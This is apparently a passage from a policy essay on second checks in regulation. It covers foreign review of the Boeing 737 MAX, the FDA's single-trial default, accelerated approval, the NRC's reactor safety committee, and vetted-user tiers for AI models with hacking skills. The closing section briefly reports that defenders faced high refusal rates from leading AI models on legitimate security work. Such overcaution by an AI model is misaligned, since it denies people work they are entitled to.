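The crashes made other countries less willing to accept American findings without checking them. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the joint review as a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. European and Canadian authorities did their own reviews before letting the MAX fly again, and cleared it in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Canada added a procedure for silencing a false stall warning, which the FAA did not require at the time. The fleet-wide changes due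 by 2029 include a way to silence the warning.

Foreign authorities had reached their own conclusions before the 737 MAX. Downer describes how the FAA and its European counterpart interpreted an identically worded rule about separating backup wiring on the Boeing 747-400. The European regulator read it more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring late in the process, which resulted in two versions of the aircraft. Neither regulator could prove the other wrong because the rule did not define how much separation was enough.

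A foreign authority is therefore most useful when it examines the evidence itself, but this also takes the most work. Repeating every check would require many specialists and delay every aircraft. Concentrating on new functions and assumptions about pilots would take less work, but the authority would have to identify them first, which the FAA had difficulty doing with MCAS.

The MAX 10 had to pass these checks too. Ostrower reported in *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in "months"* that, in October 2026, Boeing was aiming for Canadian and European approval within months. The first customer, WestJet, was a Canadian airline, so Boeing could not begin deliveries to it with the American certificate alone. On 3 December, Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) reported in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that Canada expected to approve the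 aircraft within weeks.

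## New medicines: a second trial against the cost of waiting

Foreign aviation regulators can recheck an American aircraft, but they mostly examine the same design and evidence. For a new medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long expected a second trial, with new data from different patients. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one trial would normally be enough. A second trial protects patients from a useless drug that passed the first by chance, but it is expensive, and some patients may die waiting for a drug that works.

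### From the first dose to the pharmacy

The company developing a new drug, called the sponsor, first gives it to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what dose they can tolerate. It then tries the drug on up to a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works. Pivotal trials come last and provide the main evidence for approval. They usually assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an existing treatment.

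The FDA delegates most of the testing to the drug's sponsor, which pays for these trials and runs them or hires someone else to. But FDA staff can comment on a trial's design beforehand, and the agency's doctors and statisticians go through the detailed results and often redo the analysis. They have far more information than the FAA's engineers had about MCAS. In some cases the FDA also asks an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The agency usually follows the committee's advice but does not have to.

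After approving a drug, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can order further studies. It may add a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or take the drug off the market. Trials cannot replace this monitoring, because they are too small to reveal rare harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 people.

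### Why one success was not enough

The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) traces the expectation of two trials to a law from the early 1960s, which required the FDA to review "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The agency took this to mean at least two, because it wanted to know that the first result was not a fluke.

By convention, a pivotal trial succeeds if a useless drug would do that well no more than 2.5% of the time. If two trials are independent, a useless drug passes both with a probability of

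0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625

or 0.0625%. That is about 6 useless drugs in 10,000, compared with 250 for a single trial.

A second trial also gives a good drug another chance to fail. Suppose each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, and half of 1,000 hypothetical candidates work. With one trial, the FDA would approve 12.5 useless drugs and refuse 50 good ones. With two, it would approve 0.3 useless drugs and refuse 95 good ones. The second trial prevents about 12 false grants and adds 45 false refusals. If only 100 of the 1,000 candidates worked, it would prevent 22 false grants and add only nine false refusals. As in the break-even condition, the extra check is worth more when a smaller share of candidates work.

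If chance were the only danger, it would be better to put the same patients into one big trial. The FDA could require a result that a useless drug would achieve only 0.0625% of the time. This would keep the false-grant rate of two trials but detect 91% of the good drugs instead of 81%.

The case for two separate trials therefore depends on errors other than bad luck. One clinic may have falsified its records, or one hospital's patients may be unusual in a way nobody noticed. A new trial with different doctors and patients has a good chance of exposing such errors, whereas a larger version of the old trial might repeat them.

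### What two trials can have in common

Two trials with different patients can still share errors, because the same sponsor usually designs both. The sponsor may exclude older people or those with other illnesses from both trials, so neither shows how the drug affects them. It may also compare the drug in both trials with a treatment that doctors no longer use. If the trials' errors were independent, about 6 in every 10,000 useless drugs would pass both. Even a correlation (φ) of 0.1 between the errors would raise that to about 31.

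Both trials may also rely on the same surrogate endpoint, an outcome researchers can measure sooner than the benefit patients want, such as tumour size instead of survival. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial counted deaths, and its 1989 results showed that patients on two of these drugs died more often than those on a placebo. More trials that counted only irregular heartbeats would still have made the drugs look effective.

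Suppose that 5% of useless drugs improve the substitute outcome without helping patients, and that each trial passes such a drug 90% of the time. One trial would then pass 6.9% of all useless drugs, and two would pass 4.1%. The second trial removes nearly all the drugs that passed the first by chance, but most of those that improve the substitute outcome pass again.

A weaker check of a different kind could do better here than a second trial. If it caught only half of the useless drugs but its errors were independent of the trial's, it would reduce the 6.9% to 3.4%. But without the misleading drugs, it would reduce the 2.5% only to 1.25%, which is far worse than a second trial would do. Whether to repeat the trial or look for other evidence depends on which errors are more common.

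### One trial becomes the default

Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would by default require one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence. Makary was the agency's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. The confirmatory evidence could be a second trial, but it could also come from laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies, related diseases, similar drugs or records of ordinary medical care.

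Prasad and Makary accepted that requiring a second trial cuts false positives from 250 to about 6 in 10,000 ineffective drugs, but argued that this mattered most when developers were testing inert substances more or less blindly. Developers now know much more about how a drug acts before they begin a pivotal trial. In effect, Prasad and Makary were claiming that more of the drugs entering these trials work, which would make a second trial less valuable. The reasoning is sound, but they didn't estimate how many candidates work, so it is hard to say how much less valuable a second trial has become.

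Their other main argument was that repeating a trial cannot fix a poor design. Two trials with outdated comparisons or dubious outcomes may only give false assurance, and they hoped reviewers would examine a single trial more closely. They are right that a second trial does little to correct flaws it shares with the first. But this supports requiring better trials more than it supports requiring fewer, unless reviewers really don't have time to insist on good design in both.

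Prasad and Makary also wanted to save money and time. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million and noted that one may take years. Dropping the second trial would clearly save money, but the time saved is less certain, because sponsors often run both trials at once and the second may then add little delay.

They cited imatinib, a leukaemia drug, as an example of what other evidence can do. The FDA approved it in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. The science behind it was strong, and deaths from the disease later fell so sharply that the change is visible in national statistics. But they chose this example knowing how it turned out, and the heartbeat drugs also had a plausible mechanism.

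The change is smaller than the announcement suggests. Congress has allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains. The Independent reports that roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the previous five years were approved on a single study. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the studies behind every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals most often relied on one study. Industry paid for a growing share of the studies, and Kaplan worried about how both trends affected the strength of the evidence.

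The default still matters because FDA staff now have to explain why one trial isn't enough, a question sponsors used to have to argue. Prasad and Makary said they might still ask for more trials if a drug's mechanism was unclear, or if the trial measured a short-term or surrogate outcome or had some other weakness. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, supported the change. She told reporters it would mainly affect drugs for common diseases, since the agency already approved many drugs for cancer and rare diseases on one trial.

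Deva Puranam, a former head of quality investigations at the drug company Viatris, was more worried. He argued in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* that the new standard could lead people to mistake outlier results for breakthroughs. He would accept a single trial if it was larger, more diverse and more rigorous. One big trial can match two ordinary ones, but only if the FDA also applies the stricter threshold. Makary told a reporter that one well-designed trial could achieve the same statistical power as two, but his article with Prasad did not set a stricter threshold or a minimum size.

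Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication of the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that the two officials had predicted a surge in drug development without citing any evidence. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior officials had raised concerns about how the FDA developed and announced the policy, and BioSpace's *It’s Official* reported that the dispute had pushed out at least one high-ranking official. The FDA announced the policy in a journal article. Makary said it would take effect once the agency had updated its guidance, which could take three to six months (STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*).

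### How many useless drugs should a regulator accept?

Both defaults apply much the same statistical threshold to every disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would minimize total harm. They weighed the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm of withholding a drug that works. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in a working paper with the same title.

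Write α for the chance that the trial passes a useless drug and β for the chance that it fails a good one. *N* is the number of people with the disease, and *n* is the number of patients in each half of the trial. A useless drug does harm *c*₁ to each person who takes it, and going without a good one does harm *c*₂. If half of all candidates work, the expected harm is

½(*N* *c*₁ α + *n* *c*₁) + ½(*N* *c*₂ β + *n* γ *N* *c*₂)

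The first bracket covers the harm a useless drug does to the public if the regulator approves it, and to the trial patients who take it whether or not it is approved. The second covers the harm from refusing a good drug and from waiting for the trial to finish. Each extra patient per half prolongs the wait and adds harm equal to γ times the harm of refusing a good drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so waiting for a trial with 1,000 patients in each half does 4% as much harm as refusing the drug. The regulator then chooses the trial size and threshold that minimize the total.

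They took the harms from American health statistics for 2010. To calculate *c*₂, they added deaths from a disease to the years people lived with disability from it, then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment gave a *c*₁ of 0.07, which they used for every drug.

| Disease | People affected | Severity (*c*₂) | Optimal α | Patients in each half |
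|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 22,670 | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,370 | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 185,260 | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The figures in the table come from the working paper. The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

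In the model, going without a good drug for pancreatic cancer is about ten times worse than taking a useless one, so the model allows many more false grants. For prostate cancer, taking a useless drug is slightly worse than going without a good one. But this is an average over millions of men, many of whom have slow-growing disease, so a man with an advanced tumour would have good reason to want a different threshold.

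The results also depend heavily on the assumption that half of all candidates work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that assuming 60% instead would raise the optimal α for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. If the trial stayed the same size, α would rise only to about 33%. The rest of the increase comes from a smaller optimal trial, since waiting for more evidence seems less worthwhile when more candidates work. If only 10% of candidates worked, the same formula would give an optimal α of about 4%, not far from the conventional 2.5%.

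The model also counts the entire severity of the disease as the harm of refusing a good drug, as if the drug would have removed all of it. Yet it assumes that a good drug has a modest effect, shifting patients' average result by only an eighth of the normal spread between patients. If the drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the optimal α would again be about 4%. The model strongly supports varying thresholds by disease, but 27.9% is much too sensitive to these assumptions to serve as a target.

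Neither of the FDA's defaults fits the model's results for milder diseases. Requiring two independent trials sets α at 0.0625%, about 20 times stricter than the optimum for prostate cancer. Requiring one trial sets it at 2.5%, about twice that optimum, before the FDA considers any confirmatory evidence. Woodcock says the new policy will make the most difference for common diseases, and several of the most common ones in the model have an optimum below 2.5%.

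Sponsors might also respond to a lenient threshold by testing worse drugs. If a trial costs *C* and approval earns *R*, a company can expect to profit from testing a drug it knows is useless whenever α is above *C*/*R*. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends setting α at about a quarter of that ratio, and cites an earlier conclusion that nearly all approvals would be false if α exceeded the ratio. With α at 27.9%, a $150 million trial of a useless drug would be profitable on average if approval were worth more than about $540 million.

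By the same reasoning, a second trial gives companies a reason to keep doubtful drugs out of the pool. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a $30 million trial, testing it pays only if approval is worth more than $1.2 billion. If the drug had to pass two such trials, one after the other, approval would have to be worth more than about $49 billion. These figures leave out a company's other costs and the damage to its reputation. Few companies would knowingly test a useless drug, but many must decide whether to test a doubtful one.

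### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA can also shorten patients' wait by reviewing applications faster. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews, and the agency commits to deadlines. It promised to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or within six for drugs it considered a priority. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

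Under the formal rules, a drug stays unapproved when the agency misses a deadline, so the wait continues. But the agency has strong reasons to meet its deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that a missed deadline is immediately visible to everyone and may cost the agency money. A bad decision may not come to light for years, if ever.

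Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008, *New England Journal of Medicine*) looked for signs of haste by comparing drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with those it had approved at other times. Of the near-deadline drugs, 14% later received a black box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. He published his data, a 151-page memo and corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, all approved between 1993 and 2005.

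The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other group. At the other group's lower rate, the near-deadline group would have had four or five, so the effect is about nine drugs. A gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is small enough that a few disputed warnings matter.

Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, while one with worrying data may take all the time available before the deadline. The difficult drug would then be more likely to cause safety problems later, even if nobody had rushed its review. Comparing the safety records of drugs approved early and drugs approved near the deadline therefore cannot show whether haste caused any difference.

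Carpenter and colleagues tried to do so in the 2012 study, which covered a longer period, included more kinds of safety problem, and matched similar drugs. They again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested to them that deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks. If so, some of these drugs may have deserved approval but needed a better warning from the start.

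Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalyzed the data in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they called clear errors and allowing for other differences between the drugs, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had challenged the 2008 study, so neither side was neutral. Haste remains a plausible cause of bad decisions, but these studies do not establish that it tripled the rate of safety problems.

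Even if the deadlines did lead to more safety problems, they might have been worthwhile. If all 314 drugs in the 2008 comparison had reached patients 14 months sooner, the total gain across the drugs would be about 370 years of access, against about nine more drugs with serious safety problems. This overstates the deadlines' benefit, because the fees also paid for more reviewers, who would have shortened reviews anyway. Whether the deadlines were worthwhile depends on how many of the drugs were much better than what patients already had.

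### Approving first and confirming later

A regulator can also approve a drug on condition that the sponsor keeps testing it. The FDA has offered this route, called accelerated approval, since 1992. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains that the drug first passes on a substitute outcome that predicts a benefit, often in a single pivotal trial, and that a confirmatory trial follows. Patients get the drug while they would otherwise be waiting years for that second trial. If the drug is useless, the harm should end when the confirmatory trial fails.

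This works only if the trial finishes and the regulator acts on the result. A sponsor that is already selling the drug has little reason to hurry. The trial may also struggle to recruit, because patients who can get the drug by prescription have little reason to risk a placebo. In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Many of those trials were not yet due, but 35 of the approvals had at least one trial past its original completion date.

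The drug Makena shows how long the process can take. In 2011 the FDA gave it accelerated approval to prevent premature birth, mainly because of one trial in which fewer women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. Results from the confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, showed that the drug did not reduce premature births or help the babies. The manufacturer resisted withdrawal, and the FDA did not remove its approval until 2023. Women could therefore receive the drug for 12 years, including four years after the confirmatory trial had failed.

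Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. For 20 of them, a confirmatory trial had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such a result. Those drugs may still help patients, since some trials measured only whether the cancer had stopped growing. But the confirmation sometimes relied on the same kind of substitute outcome as the original approval, so it could miss the same bad drugs.

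Congress gave the FDA more power over these trials in December 2022. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug. Starting the trial early makes it easier to recruit patients, because they cannot yet get the drug from their own doctor.

These powers do not apply to every approval based on a substitute outcome. According to a study described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended an existing drug to new uses based on such outcomes. A regular approval does not automatically require the sponsor to find out whether patients live longer.

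## Nuclear reactors: an independent committee after the regulator's own review

In the United States, a committee of outside experts reviews the case for a nuclear reactor after the regulator's own engineers have done so. Unlike a second drug trial, which brings in new patients, the committee gathers little evidence itself, so it is useful mainly when it notices something the engineers overlooked. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and radioactive sources, to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to cut the committee back to the legal minimum.

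### From application to permit

A company can apply for a permit to build a reactor and later for a licence to run it, or for a combined licence that covers both. Bowen, Ponangi and former NRC chairman Meserve (2026) describe the steps in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*. The NRC first decides whether to accept the application for review. Its engineers then compare the design and site with the regulations and write a draft safety evaluation, which is usually the longest part of the process.

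The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reads that draft, questions the staff and the applicant, and publishes a report. The staff reply to any recommendations and issue a final safety evaluation. Once they have also finished a separate environmental review, the case goes to a hearing, which the law requires even if nobody objects to the reactor. The commissioners then vote.

The committee cannot block a reactor. If it disagrees with the staff, the commissioners decide. But the law requires it to review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor, and its reports are public, so the commissioners cannot quietly ignore its advice.

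The committee has up to 15 part-time members, who are experts in different areas of reactor safety and plant operation. They report directly to the commissioners and may work no more than 130 days a year. They consider how the whole design fits together, whereas the staff tend to work in separate specialties and check compliance with the rules, so the two groups' errors should be less alike. Reading the staff's draft first could make their errors more alike, much as some second readers of breast X-rays went along with the first reader.

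Some information comes from outsiders, because most meetings are at least partly open to the public. When the committee reviewed Westinghouse's AP1000 design, it examined a technical problem that an academic at Duke University had raised, and concluded that the company's figures were conservative enough.

### Why Congress wanted an outside committee

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. It set up its first reactor safety committee in 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller, who later called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". The commission could reject the committee's advice and keep it secret.

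In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The committee wrote in an internal report that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners still voted three to one for a conditional permit, which let construction begin before the safety questions were resolved. The dissenter, Thomas Murray, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the report. The commission offered to show the report to the Joint Committee only in confidence, and refused to give it to Michigan's governor at all.

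In 1957 Congress made the advisory committee a legal requirement and its reports public. Insurers and reactor manufacturers had testified that the committee was valuable, although one insurance executive feared that publicity would discourage experts from serving. By 1961 the committee was spending time on minor changes to existing permits and licences. A 1962 law therefore let the commission decide which of those changes to send to the committee.

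### What the committee has caught

Several early reviews changed how companies built reactors. In 1959 the committee would not accept a new type of reactor at Piqua, Ohio, without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 1964 its concern that a control rod could shoot out of the core at the Connecticut Yankee plant led to design changes in large water-cooled reactors. Two years later it warned that the industry had paid too little attention to emergency planning, and the government eventually set minimum requirements for it.

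Since 2000 the NRC has issued six early site permits, which approve a location before a company commits to building there. The committee asked for action on only one, for a site at Grand Gulf on the Mississippi River. It wanted the staff to be more explicit about explosions from transport accidents on the river, and the staff had to get more information and analysis from the applicant. The committee had found a gap in the safety case, though that doesn't mean the site was dangerous.

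NuScale's small reactor is a stronger example. The committee discussed it at 40 meetings between 2016 and 2020. It concluded that the design was safe enough to build, but listed several problems it wanted to revisit. One concerned boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. If the boron became too diluted, the chain reaction could restart. By the time NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version in 2022, it had changed the design to address these problems. The committee had put them on the public record, though the company or the NRC staff might have dealt with them anyway.

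In 2023 the NRC fully adopted, or planned to adopt, about 85% of the committee's recommendations, and the rest in part. This shows that the staff found the advice reasonable, but not how many accidents it prevented.

A list of successes also does not reveal the joint miss rate. Bowen and colleagues describe no fault that both the staff and the committee overlooked, but accidents at two reactors that had gone through both reviews suggest that there were some. The Michigan reactor eventually received its operating licence, and in October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. In 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Their mistakes contributed to the accident, but reviewers of the whole plant could have asked whether its instruments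 might mislead the operators.

### How much time it adds

Bowen and colleagues measured the time between the staff's completed draft and the committee's report.

| Decision | Draft to committee report | Acceptance to final decision | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six early site permits (average) | 2.4 months | 45 months | 5.3% |
| Eight combined licences (average) | 2.5 months | 85 months | 2.9% |
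| Hermes construction permit, 2023 | 3.1 months | About 24 months | 12.7% |
| Hermes 2 construction permit, 2024 | 1.4 months | About 14 months | 9.8% |

Hermes and Hermes 2 are Kairos Power reactors of the same type. The review of Hermes 2 was much faster, and the staff issued their final safety evaluation two days after the committee's report.

These figures only approximate the delay. Small groups of members can meet while the staff are still working on the draft, so part of the committee's work adds no waiting time. But the staff may lose time preparing for those meetings, and neither they nor the applicants appear to publish how much. After the committee reported, the staff often took about as long to finish whether or not the committee had asked for changes, so abolishing it would not save that time. Abolishing it would also not make a permit arrive any sooner if the environmental review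 was still unfinished.

The committee's share of the total time will grow if the NRC speeds up the rest of the process. A review of 2.5 months is 2.9% of an 85-month process but 14% of an 18-month one.

The committee cost $5.4 million to run in 2023, mostly for its full-time federal staff. Its budget came to about $183,000 to $245,000 per report in four sample years, though reviewing a new design costs far more than reviewing a technical paper. The time that applicants and NRC staff spend on a review may cost more than the committee does.

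A rough calculation shows why delay matters more than the committee's budget. Suppose that a review costs everyone involved $5 million and delays a 345-megawatt reactor by 2.5 months. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the reactor could have sold about $38 million of electricity in that time. If a severe accident would cost $100 billion, the review pays for itself by lowering the chance of one by about 1 in 2,300 over the reactor's life. If the committee did all its work alongside the staff, a reduction of 1 in 20,000 would be enough. (This overstates the cost of delay, because the company postpones those sales and also saves some operating costs.)

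### The 18-month limit and the TerraPower permit

The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) gives the NRC 18 months to decide whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. It also requires the agency to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. The committee's reviews of applications are to focus on issues that are ["truly novel or noteworthy"](White House).

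TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, shows how quickly the NRC can now work. Like the Michigan reactor of 1956, it uses liquid sodium coolant. The dates in the table come mainly from the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*, the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor* and the NRC. PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Nuclear Plant Safety Review Sessions* gives the dates of the committee's meeting.

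| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | TerraPower applies for a construction permit after years of preparatory work |
| 14 May 2024 | The NRC accepts the application and plans to finish its safety evaluation in August 2026 |
| February 2025 | The NRC reports that its staff finished the draft a month early, and moves the target to June 2026 |
| July 2025 | The NRC moves the target to the end of 2025 |
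| 5–7 November 2025 | The committee has the permit on its agenda |
| 1 December 2025 | The staff issue the final safety evaluation |
| 4 March 2026 | The commissioners vote to authorise the permit |
| 9 March 2026 | The staff issue the permit |

The commissioners voted almost 22 months after the NRC accepted the application. This was much faster than originally planned but still longer than 18 months, although TerraPower had applied before the order existed. The final safety evaluation came less than four weeks after the committee's scheduled meeting, and the vote came three months after that. Without those four weeks, the process would still have taken nearly 21 months. TerraPower still needs a licence to operate the reactor.

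The NRC staff credited the early finish partly to a small core team, more use of audits, shorter documents and good coordination with the committee. They were describing their own work, but nothing in the dates suggests that the committee delayed the permit.

The NRC may struggle to keep up this pace. Commissioner Crowell told senators that it could meet such schedules because it was handling roughly one application at a time, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that he also said the agency had lost its most experienced people. If less experienced staff miss more problems, the committee will have more to catch. A tight deadline could make this worse, as critics feared with drug reviews.

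### A smaller committee with fewer duties

After the order, the NRC exempted two plants, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, from the committee's review when they applied to extend their licences. Until then the committee had reviewed every such extension. It had 12 members in 2023 and nine in 2026.

On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that makes the narrower role permanent, as described in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*. The committee will no longer automatically review licence extensions or regularly review the NRC's safety research, and it will lose the power to propose a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. Its reviews will also exclude security and emergency planning outside the plant, so its 1966 warning would probably now be beyond its remit. The commissioners can still ask it for a particular review. The rule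 takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December 2026.

The NRC expects to save only about $390,000 a year, roughly 7% of the committee's 2023 cost, but the extra risk may also be small. By July 2025 the NRC had approved 89 licence extensions, and Bowen and colleagues agree that most future ones will not need the committee's review. They are more critical of how the NRC excused the first two plants, because it exempted itself from its own regulation.

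The rule leaves in place the committee's legal duty to review applications for new reactors, but Congress may remove that duty. The House passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act in November 2026 (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*), and the bill then went to the Senate. When its sponsor, Representative Diana Harshbarger, introduced the bill, she said it would end mandatory review of every reactor application (*Harshbarger Introduces Bill to Refocus Nuclear Safety Reviews on Advanced Reactors*, 2026).

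The House also voted to drop the compulsory hearing when nobody asks for one. In November, the NRC adopted stricter deadlines for disputed cases, with most new reactor applications on an 18-month schedule, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

### Duplicate work or a second opinion

Harshbarger argues that the committee was essential when nuclear power was new and the government had few experts. The NRC now has plenty of expertise, so a second review of every application repeats work and slows reactor construction. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, has called the reviews lengthy and often redundant.

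But the industry does not want to abolish the committee. Maria Korsnick, who heads the institute, told Congress in June 2026 that it was "a needed body" that should focus on new issues. At the same hearing (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*), former NRC commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield said the committee had often helped when the commissioners were struggling with a technical question. He supported the bill and thought it would preserve the committee's independence.

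Bowen and colleagues are less confident. They would also let the committee skip routine applications, but they want the committee to decide which applications are routine. The commissioners have a narrower range of technical expertise than the committee and would probably rely on their staff to choose, and the staff might prefer not to have their work examined in public. A lawyer for General Electric made the same argument to Congress in 1962, saying that the committee is a weaker check on the staff if the staff choose what it sees.

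They also point to political pressure on the NRC. Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause, and other commissioners have told Congress that they worry about being next. An administration official reportedly told the agency to "rubber stamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, confirmed the remark but said he had pushed back. An outside committee offers some protection against such pressure, but it cannot refuse a permit, and the commissioners control its membership.

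Bowen and colleagues have the better argument on who should choose what the committee reviews. The most dangerous mistakes may be in applications that the staff consider routine, just as Boeing did not consider MCAS new. A committee that reviews only the applications that the staff find difficult will rarely catch those mistakes. The case for reviewing every application in full is much weaker, especially once the NRC has approved several reactors of the same design.

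To measure what it loses by skipping committee reviews, the NRC could let its staff label applications as routine and still send the committee a random sample of them. If the committee examined 30 and found nothing that needed action, the NRC could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten routine applications contained a problem the committee would catch. The sample would show how much the committee's review adds to the staff's, but it would not reveal problems that both would miss.

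## Vetted users of AI models with strong hacking skills

Some AI models developed by the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI can find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. These skills are useful to people who defend computer systems and to people who attack them, so the companies block much of this work for the public and lift some of the blocks for users they have vetted.

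### Why the public gets a restricted version

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had been there for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

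Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to repair important systems before attackers had similar tools. The project later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

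Vetting users is more complicated than blocking dangerous requests for everyone, but it gives the company information that a request alone does not contain. A request to test whether a flaw is exploitable can look the same whether it comes from the system's owner or an intruder. In June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of models' hacking skills. Its public models still help anyone review code, find flaws in their own software and fix known ones. But automatic filters may interrupt work such as malware analysis, and many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

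### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models (CNA). The new programme has three tiers, which offer the same models, including Mythos, but differ in what the safeguards block. The table combines Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), with Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

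| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration, description of the work | The same, plus evidence of genuine testing work | In-depth review with the US government |
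| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| What stays blocked | Most offensive work | Ransomware, physical damage, attacks on high-risk safety systems | Very little |

Anthropic also prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

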